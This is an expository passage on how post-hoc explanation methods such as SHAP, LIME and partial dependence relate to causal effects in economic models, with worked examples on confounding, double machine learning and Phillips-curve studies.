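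Even a plot of many SHAP values can be misread. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a model of heart disease in which the SHAP values for age rise with age. The attributions to other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, may also depend on the patient's age, so a doctor can't assume that the predicted risk rises by the same amount. Similarly, in the loan model, removing the unemployed borrower's high debt lowers the predicted risk by 40 points, of which 35 appear in the attribution to debt and 5 in the attribution to unemployment.

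### What remains after rescaling

Ragodos and colleagues tried to correct the misreading by dividing each SHAP value by the input's distance from its mean. The average ranking score rose from about 0 to about 0.6, and the sign for credit score was right much more often. But the signs for marriage and having a cosigner were right less often.

One would expect this if the network had learned the wrong sign for marriage. Its raw SHAP values would be negative for married applicants and positive for unmarried ones, so they would match the true sign for the unmarried half by coincidence. The rescaled values would be negative for everyone and never match, so rescaling would have revealed the network's error. The error hardly affects predictions because marriage has one fiftieth of the weight of the credit score. A logistic regression might have made the same mistake, but its standard error would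 probably have shown that the estimate was unreliable.

The network's use of the credit score is also hard to determine, because the simulation calculates the score exactly from credit history, inquiries, late payments and credit use. As with the duplicated debt records, a network can rely on either the score or those four inputs and make identical predictions. Networks that predicted better had explanations closer to the true effects, but the explanations still differed from those effects even for a network that ranked a random approved applicant above a random rejected one 99% of the time.

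Some of the remaining mismatch arises because Ragodos and colleagues count an input's total effect, including its influence on other inputs. An extra credit inquiry lowers an applicant's total directly and also lowers their credit score, and the indirect effect through the score is probably larger. SHAP and LIME vary the inquiries without recalculating the score, so even a perfect explanation of the true rule would miss the indirect effect. The results improved when the inputs were made independent, but this also made the total effects equal to the direct effects, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

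So misreading can explain nearly all of SHAP's failure on signs, but not LIME's, because LIME estimates slopes. It also can't explain why the rescaled rankings reach only 0.6. That probably reflects a combination of the network's errors, the redundant inputs and the yardstick.

### Fixes and a check on real loans

Ragodos and colleagues prove that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model if it uses enough variants and doesn't group the input values. In practice, they improved its results by raising the number of variants from 1,000 to 10,000 and the width from about 2.4 to 10,000. That width gives nearly every variant the same weight, which is harmless here because the lender's rule is linear. If the rule were curved, so large a width would hide differences between applicants.

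A simpler network with two hidden units predicted almost as well as one with 100, and its explanations were closer to the true effects on several measures. Averaging 100 LIME runs with different random seeds improved all three test results. Averaging over ten different networks improved LIME's signs and rankings but made no significant difference to SHAP. Averaging SHAP and LIME didn't help.

The researchers then tried their recommendations on mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. For SHAP, they used a small network and rescaled the values. For LIME, they averaged over ten small networks with ten runs each. Compared with the default settings, SHAP's signs improved for ten of the twelve inputs, and its rankings improved substantially. LIME's rankings also improved, as did its signs for three inputs.

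The benchmark here was a published logistic regression on the same data, so the check measures agreement with that regression, not with the truth. If a network had correctly found a curved relationship, the check could have counted it as an error. The regression's largest coefficient, 4.7, is for the type of buyer that purchased the loan, coded from 0 to 9. Lenders presumably sell loans only after approving them, so this input may record a consequence of approval. Agreement with the coefficient would then be weak evidence of how lenders decide.

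Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use post-hoc explanations to propose hypotheses and then test them by other means. Their experiments support that advice for anyone who wants to estimate partial effects. But the experiments don't show that SHAP inaccurately measures what it is designed to measure.

### Accurate predictions with wrong slopes

Even when inputs are independent, a model can predict accurately and have the wrong partial effects. Suppose the true relationship is $f(x) = x$ and the fitted model is

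$$\hat f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The model's predictions are never off by more than 0.01. But its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative for almost half of the values of $x$. An analyst who reported the slope correctly would be describing tiny ripples in the model that don't exist in the data.

Such ripples matter much less for larger changes in $x$. Raising $x$ by 1 changes the prediction by between 0.98 and 1.02, close to the true change of 1. A researcher who wants to describe the data should therefore compare predictions for realistic cases that are reasonably far apart. If the model's errors are small for those cases, and not just on average, the error in the comparison will also be small.

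### Can better models and explanations close the gap?

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that some of the gap would remain even with a perfect model and a perfect explanation. They call a model reliable if its predictions match the outcomes. An explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither property requires the model to work the way the world does, so together they can't justify a claim about structure, by which Oh and Jin mean causes, mechanisms and what would happen in other circumstances.

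They develop the argument through three cases. In the first, researchers trained networks to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks predicted well on held-out images, and explanations correctly showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides. The markers predicted infection only because the images of infected and healthy people came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

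Testing a model elsewhere exposes that kind of shortcut, but not the one in Oh and Jin's second case, which works everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones. A model that uses position then makes the same predictions as one that uses signs of disease, in every hospital where anyone could test them. A faithful explanation would show which of the two a model uses, but not which one reflects the disease. The models' predictions would differ for a sick patient lying in the healthy position, but someone would have to arrange that deliberately. The mortgage relief programme's cutoffs did something similar for debt by creating groups of borrowers with the same monthly payments but different amounts of debt, which rarely happens by itself.

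In the third case, two models match the world on every possible input, but only one works internally as the world does. Both can have faithful explanations. A scientist who happens to have the right model would be correct about the world's structure only by luck, because the same evidence would have supported a false belief if she had the other model.

This last case is convincing for explanations of a model's internal workings, but less so for SHAP or partial dependence. Those methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so with the same background data they give identical results for both models. The scientist would learn the same correct facts about how outcomes vary with the inputs, whichever model she had. If the models also correctly predicted what happens when someone deliberately changes an input, a policymaker could use them to estimate the effect of a change, and only the mechanism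 would remain unknown. But no test on existing records can establish that a model predicts the effects of such changes correctly.

Researchers could instead restrict the set of models from the start to those with the right causal structure. Oh and Jin reply that the structure would then come from the researchers' assumption and not from the explanation. The $\alpha$ in the lottery formula also gets its meaning from an assumption. In a related argument, McCormick (2026) says in *Position* that when data have very many inputs, incompatible mechanisms can produce nearly the same relationships wherever there are observations, so accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are not enough to identify the mechanism.

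Oh and Jin exclude predictive regularities from what they call structure, so their argument doesn't rule out using a reliable model to learn whether borrowers with more debt default more often than others with the same income. A faithful explanation can be enough for that purpose if the model is accurate for the relevant borrowers and the explanation uses only realistic cases.

### Possible and actual explanations

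Two years earlier, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argued that approximate explanations can produce scientific knowledge. Science often uses simplified models that are not strictly true, and Oh argues that post-hoc explanations can be useful in the same way if researchers state the explanations' limits and test the ideas they suggest.

Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained neural networks on microscope images and used explanation methods to see which parts of the tissue mattered. The best network focused on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures, although theories of the disease usually centre on the beta cells that make insulin. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells, controlling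 for age, sex and body mass index. The clusters were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

The measurement is the evidence for that finding, and it would be just as strong if the idea had come from a hunch. The explanation was useful because the researchers learned from it what to measure. This fits the concession in the 2026 paper that explanations can suggest hypotheses when outside evidence supports them. Oh acknowledges relying on one main case study and lacking a measurable standard for how accurate an approximation needs to be.

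Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* gives a fuller account of what such a hypothesis is worth. It starts with Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, which Schelling first ran with two types of coins on a checkerboard. Each coin moves to an empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. After several rounds the board is segregated, although the rule never required a majority of similar neighbours. The model explains how segregation could arise from mild preferences, but it doesn't establish that real cities became segregated this way. Researchers didn't find evidence that such preferences matter until years later, and that evidence was limited.

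Sullivan calls the lack of evidence connecting a model to the world "link uncertainty", and argues that it limits understanding more than opacity does. She compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help explain why a mole needs a biopsy. Another predicts many diseases from patients' medical records. It partly tracks doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so it suggests hypotheses about disease without confirming them. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, and it was right for 91% of pairs of men when it had five photographs of each person. Its creators took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and pose.

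Accuracy didn't determine how much each network explained. But this comparison doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Researchers could recognise the problem with the third network only because they had some idea of what it was using, and a faithful explanation provides that kind of information.

Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, treats machine-learning models as highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling what they describe. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that this comparison overstates how much machine-learning models explain. Unlike toy models, they are grounded in data from the start, but they lack an account of the causal mechanism behind the relationships they find. Jensen therefore compares them to phenomenological models, which describe regularities without explaining them.

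Jensen's description fits the economic examples better. Schelling proposed a mechanism before there was evidence for it. Buckmann and Joseph's models show that large falls in share prices tend to precede large rises in unemployment, but they don't provide a possible explanation. Households might cut spending when they lose wealth, or share prices might fall because investors already expect a recession. An economist would have to propose these explanations before anyone could test them.

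### When a regression summary is enough

A decision-maker may not need to know the structure, or even the exact relationship. Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025), in *Explaining Models*, study someone who has to choose an action but can't understand the true relationship $f$ between inputs $x$ and outputs $y$. An analyst who knows $f$ completely summarises it with a simpler function, such as a straight line fitted by least squares. The decision-maker's payoff from action $a$ has the form

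$$u(x,y,a) = w_0(a) + x\cdot w_1(a) + y\cdot w_2(a),$$

so inputs and outputs affect it separately.

Yang and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker cares only about the average payoff, acting as if the regression summary were the truth gives the same payoff as understanding $f$ itself. A least-squares regression with an intercept has errors that average zero, so the summary has the same average output as $f$, and payoffs of this form depend on $f$ only through that average.

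Suppose a programme's benefit to each person is $x^2$, where $x$ is a standard normal characteristic, and the programme costs 0.8 per person. The straight line that best fits the benefit is flat at 1. A policymaker who must offer the programme to everyone or no one would be right to offer it, because the average benefit of 1 exceeds the cost. But the programme costs more than it is worth for about 63% of people, and the line doesn't show who they are. Choosing recipients by their value of $x$ would make the payoff depend on inputs and outputs jointly, which the theorem doesn't allow.

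The theorem therefore provides weak support for interpreting regression slopes, because the policymaker would have done equally well knowing only the average benefit.

The guarantee also requires the analyst to use exactly the population that the decision-maker cares about. A lender who owns a model may be able to run it on every applicant, but an economist usually has only a sample. Yang and colleagues prove that within any margin of sampling error, however small, there is some sample distribution for which the summary provides no useful guarantee about the average payoff.

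A simple case shows why. Let groups A and B each be half of the population, with average outcomes $a$ and $b$, but let the sample contain 51% from A and 49% from B. If the summary is the sample average $m$, the true average is

$$m + 0.01(b-a).$$

If the difference between the groups could be any size, the true average could be anything. If the outcomes are default rates, which lie between 0 and 100%, $m$ is wrong by at most one percentage point. With a continuous input such as income, limits on the outcome are not enough to bound the error, because the sample contains only some incomes and the relationship could take any shape between them. Assuming the relationship is smooth would help.

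The theorem allows for every bounded relationship, however erratic, and shows only that some harmful sampling error exists. It implies that the usefulness of regressions on ordinary samples depends on assumptions about the relationship or the sampling, not that such regressions are usually useless.

The results are worse for someone who cares about the worst outcome, such as a regulator of self-driving cars who wants to prevent accidents in all conditions. A summary with a limited number of coefficients leaves the output unrestricted at almost every individual input, so it can't improve the regulator's guaranteed payoff, even if the analyst knows the model completely. Yang and colleagues include SHAP and the basic form of LIME among the methods that produce such summaries. They suggest that an analyst who knows the regulator's goals could recommend an action instead of explaining the model,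 although this doesn't work well when many people with different goals rely on the same analysis.

Theory can also make explanations useful again by ruling out some relationships. For example, if economists have good reason to think that a programme's benefit never falls as income rises, an estimate of the benefit to the poorest recipients is also a minimum for everyone else.

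## Can an attribution be read as a cause?

Hotels charge more on nights when they expect to be full, so a model that predicts occupancy from prices learns that high prices go with high occupancy. SHAP would give a high price a positive attribution, which would correctly describe both the model and the data. But the attribution can't be read as the effect of raising prices, because a hotel that raised its prices would lose guests.

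Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, uses this example to distinguish prediction from causal inference. A hotel chain can use the positive relationship between price and occupancy to predict its competitors' occupancy from their public prices. What would happen if the chain reprogrammed its pricing software to charge 5% more in every situation is a causal question, but its records mostly show the software raising prices because demand was already high.

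Testing the model on held-out nights doesn't help, because the same software set the prices on those nights too. Athey points out that a model with the true, negative effect of price would fit those nights worse than one with the positive relationship. The causal model would predict better only if the hotel changed how it sets prices.

### A missing common cause

Demand raises both the price and the occupancy of a hotel. Economists call such a common cause a confounder, and the error from leaving it out is omitted-variable bias. A wage example shows how large the error is. Let $S$ be a worker's years of schooling and $A$ a measure of ability, and suppose that

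$$\text{wage} = 2S + 3A + \text{noise}, \qquad A = 0.5\,S + u,$$

where wages are in dollars per hour and $u$ is unrelated to schooling. The second equation says only that people with more schooling have more ability on average, perhaps because able pupils stay in school longer. Substituting it into the first gives

$$\text{wage} = (2 + 3 \times 0.5)\,S + 3u + \text{noise} = 3.5\,S + 3u + \text{noise}.$$

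A regression of wages on schooling alone therefore has a slope of $3.50, although an extra year would raise a given worker's wage by only $2. The $1.50 bias is the omitted variable's effect on wages times the amount that variable rises with each year of schooling. In the hotel example, the same kind of bias reverses the sign.

A black box with schooling as its only input would also learn the slope of 3.5, because that is the difference in average wages between people whose schooling differs by a year. More data would only make the estimate more precise. Cross-validation would also lead to the choice of 3.5 over the causal slope of 2. If schooling has a standard deviation of two years, using 2 instead would raise the mean squared error by $1.5^2 \times 2^2 = 9$.

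Accuracy may hardly change when a confounder is missing. *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, an example in scikit-learn's documentation, simulates 10,000 workers. A college degree adds 2 to the hourly wage and each unit of ability adds 5, while experience and a parent's wage also affect it. A linear regression on all four inputs explains 97.5% of the variation in wages in a test set and recovers the true coefficients. Without ability, it still explains 96.8%, but the coefficient on the degree is too high. The simulation's formulas imply that graduates have about 0.19 more units of ability on average than other workers, so the estimated coefficient should be about 3 instead of the true 2.

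### A consequence among the inputs

Adding more inputs can cause the opposite error. Keep the two wage equations, but let $A$ be a test of skills at age 30, and suppose that each year of schooling raises the score by 0.5. An extra year then raises wages by $2 directly and by another $1.50 through better skills, so its total effect is $3.50. A model that includes the test score holds skills fixed and gives schooling a slope of 2.

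The data in the two cases could be identical, yet the regression without $A$ is wrong in the first and right in the second. Which case applies depends on whether ability affects schooling or schooling affects skills, and no explanation method can determine that.

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, give a case in which the direct and total effects have opposite signs. Parental income $P$ raises school funding $F$, and both affect graduates' starting salary:

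$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{salary} = F - P^2 + \text{noise}.$$

With funding held fixed, raising $P$ from 0 to 1 lowers the salary by 1. But raising $P$ also raises funding by 2, so the salary rises by 1 overall. Partial dependence holds funding fixed, so even a perfect model's plot would show children's salaries falling as their parents get richer. A random forest fitted to these data also got the direct effect wrong, because its plot rose where the true direct effect is negative.

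If an input affects the outcome only through another input, its direct effect is zero and a good model may ignore it. Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, warns that explanation methods can therefore rate an important cause as irrelevant even when it is highly correlated with the outcome. For exploratory work, he recommends also measuring how strongly each variable on its own is related to the outcome.

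Sometimes a researcher wants the direct effect. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) looks at house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Prices are higher farther from the main employment centres, but a random forest's predictions fall with distance when crime, pollution and the other inputs stay fixed. People may well pay more to live near work and less to live near crime. A buyer choosing between otherwise similar areas needs the result with the other inputs fixed, though it is a poor guide to how prices change overall as one moves out of the city.

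### When partial dependence measures an effect

Zhao and Hastie show that partial dependence does have a causal meaning under certain conditions. Let $x_1$ be the possible cause and $x_2$ all the other inputs. Causal inference has a standard formula for the average outcome if someone set $x_1$ to the value $v$ for everybody, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes with a "do":

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_1 = v)] = \int \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_1 = v,\, x_2]\, dP(x_2).$$

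The back-door adjustment formula averages $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_1, x_2]$ over everyone's $x_2$. Partial dependence does the same calculation with a model's predictions, which estimate that expectation when the model is trained to minimise squared error.

The formula is valid if the other inputs block every "back-door path", meaning every route by which a common cause could link $x_1$ to the outcome, and if none of those inputs is a consequence of $x_1$.

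In the first wage example, a correct model with both inputs has a partial dependence of $2S$ plus a constant, because the calculation holds each person's ability fixed as schooling changes. Averaging the predictions only over people who have each level of schooling would give $3.5S$. In this example, the partial dependence gives the causal effect even though schooling and ability are correlated. The second example has the same plot, but the test score is a consequence of schooling, which violates the condition on consequences, so the slope of 2 measures only schooling's direct effect.

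Including every variable that predates the cause can also mislead. If a college admits applicants who have good grades or rich parents, grades and wealth will be negatively related among its students, even if they are unrelated among applicants. Adjusting for a variable that two other variables affect can create a misleading relationship between them in the same way. An economist therefore needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, to decide which inputs belong in the model.

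The data must also contain enough variation. If a hotel never charges low prices during a trade fair, the plot relies on the model's predictions for cheap trade-fair nights, even though the data contain none.

Zhao and Hastie apply the formula to air pollution in the Boston data, assuming that pollution does not affect the other inputs and that those inputs include all the confounders. In three tree-based models, predicted prices hardly change with nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per ten million, then drop. The curves for individual areas drop at the same point. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or is a proxy for something missing from the data. They recommend treating such plots as hypotheses to test in a carefully designed study.

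A less demanding question is whether an input is a cause at all. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* that changing an input in a model changes the average prediction if and only if the input is a direct cause of the outcome. The proof requires that the model match the data exactly, that the inputs include every relevant variable and no consequence of the outcome, and that no effects cancel out. If variables are missing, changing some inputs that are not causes can also change the average prediction. Correctly identifying a cause also does not establish the size of its effect. In the scikit-learn simulation, a degree does raise wages, but by 2, not 3.

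### Shapley values with a causal graph

Marginal Shapley values, like partial dependence, leave out effects that one input has through another. *Causal Shapley Values* changes how the method fills in absent inputs. The expected prediction for a set $S$ of inputs becomes

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big],$$

so the absent inputs take the values they would have if someone had set the inputs in $S$. The attributions still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

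Suppose a wage model takes schooling and parental income as inputs but uses only schooling, so $f = \text{schooling}$. Both inputs are measured as deviations from their averages, and people whose parents earn one unit more have 0.8 units more schooling on average. For a worker one unit above average on both, the model predicts 1. If parental income causes the difference in schooling, setting income to 1 raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8. Income then adds 0.8 if it is set before schooling and 0 if it is set after, so its attribution is the average, 0.4. If some third factor causes both, setting income doesn't change schooling, and income's attribution is 0.

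| Why income and schooling are correlated | Marginal (income, schooling) | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income raises schooling | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| A third factor raises both | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 |

Marginal and conditional values are the same in both rows because they use no causal information.

The last column uses the method from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), which still fills in absent inputs conditionally but averages only over orders in which causes come before their consequences. This gives up symmetry and moves credit towards the earliest causes. In the second row neither input causes the other, so both orders count and income gets credit for an effect it doesn't have.

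Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. To calculate asymmetric Shapley values, they placed age, sex, race and native country before inputs such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts many of the later inputs. An economist who looked only at the ordinary values could conclude that sex hardly matters to income, even though much of the relationship runs through occupation and hours worked.

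Asymmetric values depend on the order the analyst chooses. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that predicts 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When the prediction is 1, each input gets 1/4. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the values become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no influence on the second.

Neither method requires a complete graph. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for both, the analyst can give a partial ordering in which some inputs share a position. For causal values, the analyst must also state whether a common cause explains the correlations among inputs in the same position. If it doesn't, the software assumes that those inputs affect each other.

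This graph covers only the inputs, and the function being explained is still the fitted model. If the wage model omits ability, its slope for schooling is 3.5, and causal Shapley values divide up predictions that contain this bias. The plots that Loftus and colleagues propose, which let other inputs respond as one input changes, have the same limitation. These methods give an input's total effect on the prediction, which equals its effect on the outcome only if the model itself has the right causal structure.

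### Double machine learning

A different approach is to choose the causal quantity first and use black boxes only to estimate it. Victor Chernozhukov and co-authors introduced double machine learning in 2018 for this purpose. Let $y$ be a hotel's occupancy, $d$ its price and $x$ the controls, such as the date, local events and the weather. The simplest version assumes

$$y = \theta d + g(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad d = m(x) + v.$$

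The target is $\theta$, the effect of price on occupancy. The functions $g$ and $m$ can have any shape, and nobody needs to interpret them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the nights at random into groups, and set one group aside.
2. On the remaining nights, train one black box to predict occupancy from the controls and another to predict price from the controls. The occupancy model does not use the price.
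3. For each night in the group set aside, subtract the predicted occupancy and price from the actual ones.
4. Repeat until every group has been set aside once.
5. Regress the occupancy residuals on the price residuals. The slope is the estimate of $\theta$.

Four invented nights show the effect of the subtraction:

| Night | Price: predicted, actual | Residual | Occupancy: predicted, actual | Residual |
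|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet Tuesday | $100, $110 | +10 | 50%, 46% | −4 |
| Quiet Wednesday | $100, $90 | −10 | 50%, 53% | +3 |
| Trade fair | $250, $260 | +10 | 95%, 93% | −2 |
| Concert | $250, $240 | −10 | 95%, 98% | +3 |

A regression of actual occupancy on actual price has a slope of about +0.3 percentage points per dollar. Regressing the occupancy residuals on the price residuals gives a slope of −0.3. Subtracting the predictions removes the difference between busy and quiet nights, so the second regression compares nights when the hotel charged more than usual for the conditions with nights when it charged less.

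In the equations, the average outcome given the controls is $\theta m(x) + g(x)$. Subtracting it from $y$ leaves

$$y - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \theta\,\big(d - m(x)\big) + \varepsilon,$$

and $g$ has disappeared.

A hotel could instead train one model on price and the controls together and plot its partial dependence on price. This would also work with unlimited data. But a model trained to predict occupancy may shrink or drop a control that adds little accuracy once price is available, as the LASSO did with house characteristics, and price then absorbs part of that control's effect. Double machine learning is much less sensitive to such mistakes. If the occupancy model is off by $a(x)$ and the price model by $b(x)$, the bias depends on the averages of $ab$ and $b^2$, so small errors produce a much smaller bias. It is enough for both errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the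 number of observations, though the errors of flexible models don't always shrink that fast.

Setting nights aside in turn is a form of cross-fitting. Without it, the residuals would be too small on any nights whose prices the model had memorised.

The causal interpretation rests on assumptions about the hotel:

- The controls include every common cause of price and occupancy. If a manager raises prices after a run of phone enquiries that the data don't record, the price residuals still contain demand, and the estimate is too high.
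- No control is a consequence of the price. The number of bookings made after a price change would be a bad control.
- Prices vary for reasons other than the controls. If software sets the price by a fixed rule from the same variables, the price residuals are zero and there is nothing to compare.
- The effect is the same on every night. If it isn't, the procedure estimates a weighted average, with more weight on conditions in which prices vary a lot. Other versions of the method target a plain average effect.

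The two black boxes' accuracy on a test set doesn't tell us whether the controls are complete. Athey notes that assumptions of this kind usually can't be checked even with unlimited data, and that a violation biases the estimate in the same way in the training and test sets. She sees machine learning's contribution as finding the right shape for the controls. If a confounder is missing, an economist needs another source of variation, such as a randomised pricing experiment or an instrumental variable. An instrument here could be a cost that changes a hotel's prices but is unrelated to guests' demand.

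*Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* applies an earlier method of this type to real hotel rooms. Comparing bookings shortly before and after each price change gave estimates too noisy to use for pricing, because bookings for any one room type are infrequent. The machine-learning method could use all the bookings and all the variation in prices and the software's recommendations, while controlling for many other factors.

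### Treatment effects in a randomised experiment

Randomisation removes confounding, because chance decides who gets the treatment. An analyst can then use a black box to study how the effect differs between people. Joseph does this with Shapley–Taylor terms, which separate main effects from interactions. The background sample contains only untreated people, so the base value is their average prediction. A treated person's prediction is the base value plus a term for the treatment alone, terms for its interactions with other inputs, and terms that don't involve the treatment. Averaging the terms that involve the treatment over the treated people estimates the average treatment effect.

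In a simulation, Joseph assigned the treatment $t$ by a fair coin and generated outcomes from $t + t x_1 + x_1 x_2$ plus noise. The treatment's effect on a person is therefore $1 + x_1$, which averages 1. Support vector machines learned the varying part of the effect almost perfectly. Random forests estimated it less accurately because trees approximate smooth relationships with steps.

The real data come from an experiment in Brazil with about 900 schools and 25,000 pupils. Some schools added financial education to their lessons for 17 months. Joseph predicted pupils' later scores on a test of financial knowledge and used Shapley regressions to check whether the models' attributions matched the outcomes. With all 41 inputs, the coefficients on the treatment were significant, but the confidence intervals excluded 1 for all three models. Joseph then refitted the models with only the treatment,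 the earlier test score, whether the pupil had repeated a year, and the intention to save. The coefficients were then 1.02 for the random forest, 1.07 for the support vector machine and 1.00 for the neural network, and all three intervals included 1.

The smaller models also gave similar sizes for the treatment's main term. Averaged over all pupils, it was 3.1% to 3.5% of the mean score. The term is zero for untreated pupils, so the gain for a pupil who had the lessons is larger.

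The random forest and the neural network both estimated larger gains from the lessons for pupils who already knew more about finance. The highest and lowest points of the curve relating gains to prior knowledge differed by about half the average main effect. Joseph suggests that schools might need different curricula for pupils with different starting knowledge. The support vector machine, which had done best in the simulation, showed no such pattern.

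The average effect is causal because the treatment was randomised, and a simple comparison of treated and untreated schools would also estimate it. The pattern across pupils has weaker support. Earlier scores were not randomised, so pupils with high scores may gain more because of their family or school, and teaching lower-scoring pupils some finance beforehand might not raise their gains. The programme also treated whole schools, while the method assumes pupils are independent observations, so its confidence intervals may be too narrow.

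### When people respond to the policy

A correctly estimated effect can still change when a government bases a policy on it. Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the forecasting models of the time, and economists call it the Lucas critique. People act partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so relationships that held under the old policy may change too.

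Inflation and unemployment are the standard example. Suppose that

$$\text{unemployment} = 5 - 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}),$$

with everything in percent, because firms hire more when prices rise faster than they and their workers had planned for. If everyone expects 2% inflation and it turns out to be 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. A central bank that randomly surprised the public would correctly estimate that each point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. But if the bank then adopted 4% inflation as its permanent policy, people would come to expect 4%, and unemployment would return to 5%. Neither a larger dataset from the period of surprises nor a more faithful explanation of a model trained on it would reveal this.

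Individuals can respond to a prediction model in a similar way. Athey discusses lenders that predict repayment from mobile-phone records. If visiting certain parts of a city improves an applicant's score, people who want a loan can start going there, and the visits will no longer predict repayment well.

Economists try to address this by estimating quantities that should stay the same when the policy changes, such as how much people value time and money. Athey cites Daniel McFadden's work on transport in the 1970s. McFadden assumed that commuters choose the option they value most, which let him estimate their preferences from existing choices and predict how many would use a new rail service. This method can predict the effects of untried policies only if the preferences are stable and the theory of how people choose is approximately right.

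## What have explained models shown about inflation, crises and asset returns?

Applied studies of inflation, financial crises and stock returns rarely meet the conditions for a causal interpretation. Most fit a black-box model to historical data, explain it with Shapley values or partial dependence plots, and compare the results with economic theory. They can still find patterns that a linear regression would miss. A pattern is more credible if the model predicts better than a simple rule and the pattern reappears when the model is refitted on other data.

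### The Phillips curve in Canada

The Phillips curve relates unemployment to inflation and, in its usual form, inflation is lower when unemployment is high. Agyekum (2026), in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, looked for this relation in 172 months of Canadian data, from January 2012 to April 2026. The inputs were the previous twelve months of unemployment and inflation, plus the calendar month. Agyekum compared tree models and neural networks with standard linear models, including ARIMA, which forecasts inflation from its own past values and past forecast errors.

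Agyekum applied SHAP to a gradient-boosting model that forecasts one month ahead. At that horizon, the model's root-mean-squared error was 0.92 percentage points, almost twice the 0.49 of ARIMA, a benchmark that does not use unemployment. Twelve months ahead, gradient boosting was more accurate, with an error of 0.94 compared with 3.32 for ARIMA.

The long-horizon results also need checking. Forecast errors normally grow with the horizon, but gradient boosting was about as accurate at twelve months as at one, and the random forest did better at twelve months than at six. The twelve-month test covers 45 forecasts instead of 57, which may partly explain this. Training on outcomes from after the forecast date would also produce this pattern, although Agyekum reports using only data available at the time. At three months, ARIMA has the lower error in the paper's table, but the significance test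 result is in favour of gradient boosting.

According to SHAP, the model relied mainly on recent inflation. Last month's inflation had an average absolute attribution of 0.57 points, compared with about 0.05 for each of the most important unemployment inputs. The attribution to last month's unemployment was roughly flat at rates between 5% and 6.5%, then fell, most steeply above 10%. This shape would be new, since earlier American research found the Phillips curve steepest when unemployment is low. But Canadian unemployment exceeded 10% only during the 2020 pandemic shock, and Agyekum warns against generalising from those few months.

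A random forest produced a similar curve, so the shape is not specific to gradient boosting. It may still be specific to 2020, because both models learned from the same pandemic months. Unemployment changes little from one month to the next, so neighbouring values are correlated and the trees can use any of several, but the plot shows the attribution to only one. Adding up the twelve unemployment attributions for each forecast would have been a simple improvement.

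The evidence therefore describes the fitted model and provides little information about the Canadian economy. In the same paper's linear tests, past unemployment did not significantly improve inflation predictions at any lag up to twelve months.

### Thresholds in Indian inflation

Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta (2025), in *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India*, studied 93 quarters of Indian data from 2000 to early 2023. Their inputs included past inflation, expected inflation, exchange rates, oil prices, rainfall and the output gap (how far GDP is from its estimated trend). They compared several models on the last 24 quarters and chose a random forest as the one to explain.

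The forest's errors were 20% to 40% smaller than those of linear regressions. One quarter ahead, however, its error was 1.06 percentage points, compared with 0.94 for a random walk, which predicts that inflation will stay where it is. Four quarters ahead, the forest's error was 0.89 and the random walk's was 1.74. But in a second comparison in the same paper, the forest's four-quarter error was 1.81, almost the same as the 1.80 of an autoregression with four lags. The size of the forest's advantage at long horizons is therefore uncertain.

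In the partial dependence plots, predicted inflation rose in steps as expected inflation passed about 4.75% and 7.25%. The effect of past inflation also increased sharply somewhere between 5% and 6%. Such thresholds would matter to India's central bank, which aims to keep inflation between 2% and 6%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that expectations may move away from the target when inflation is already high.

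The thresholds may partly reflect the method. A forest is built from trees, so it can show steps where the true relationship is smooth. The plot also uses only ten values of expected inflation, from 1.8% to 8.4%. They are about 0.7 percentage points apart, so the plot can't locate a threshold more precisely than that.

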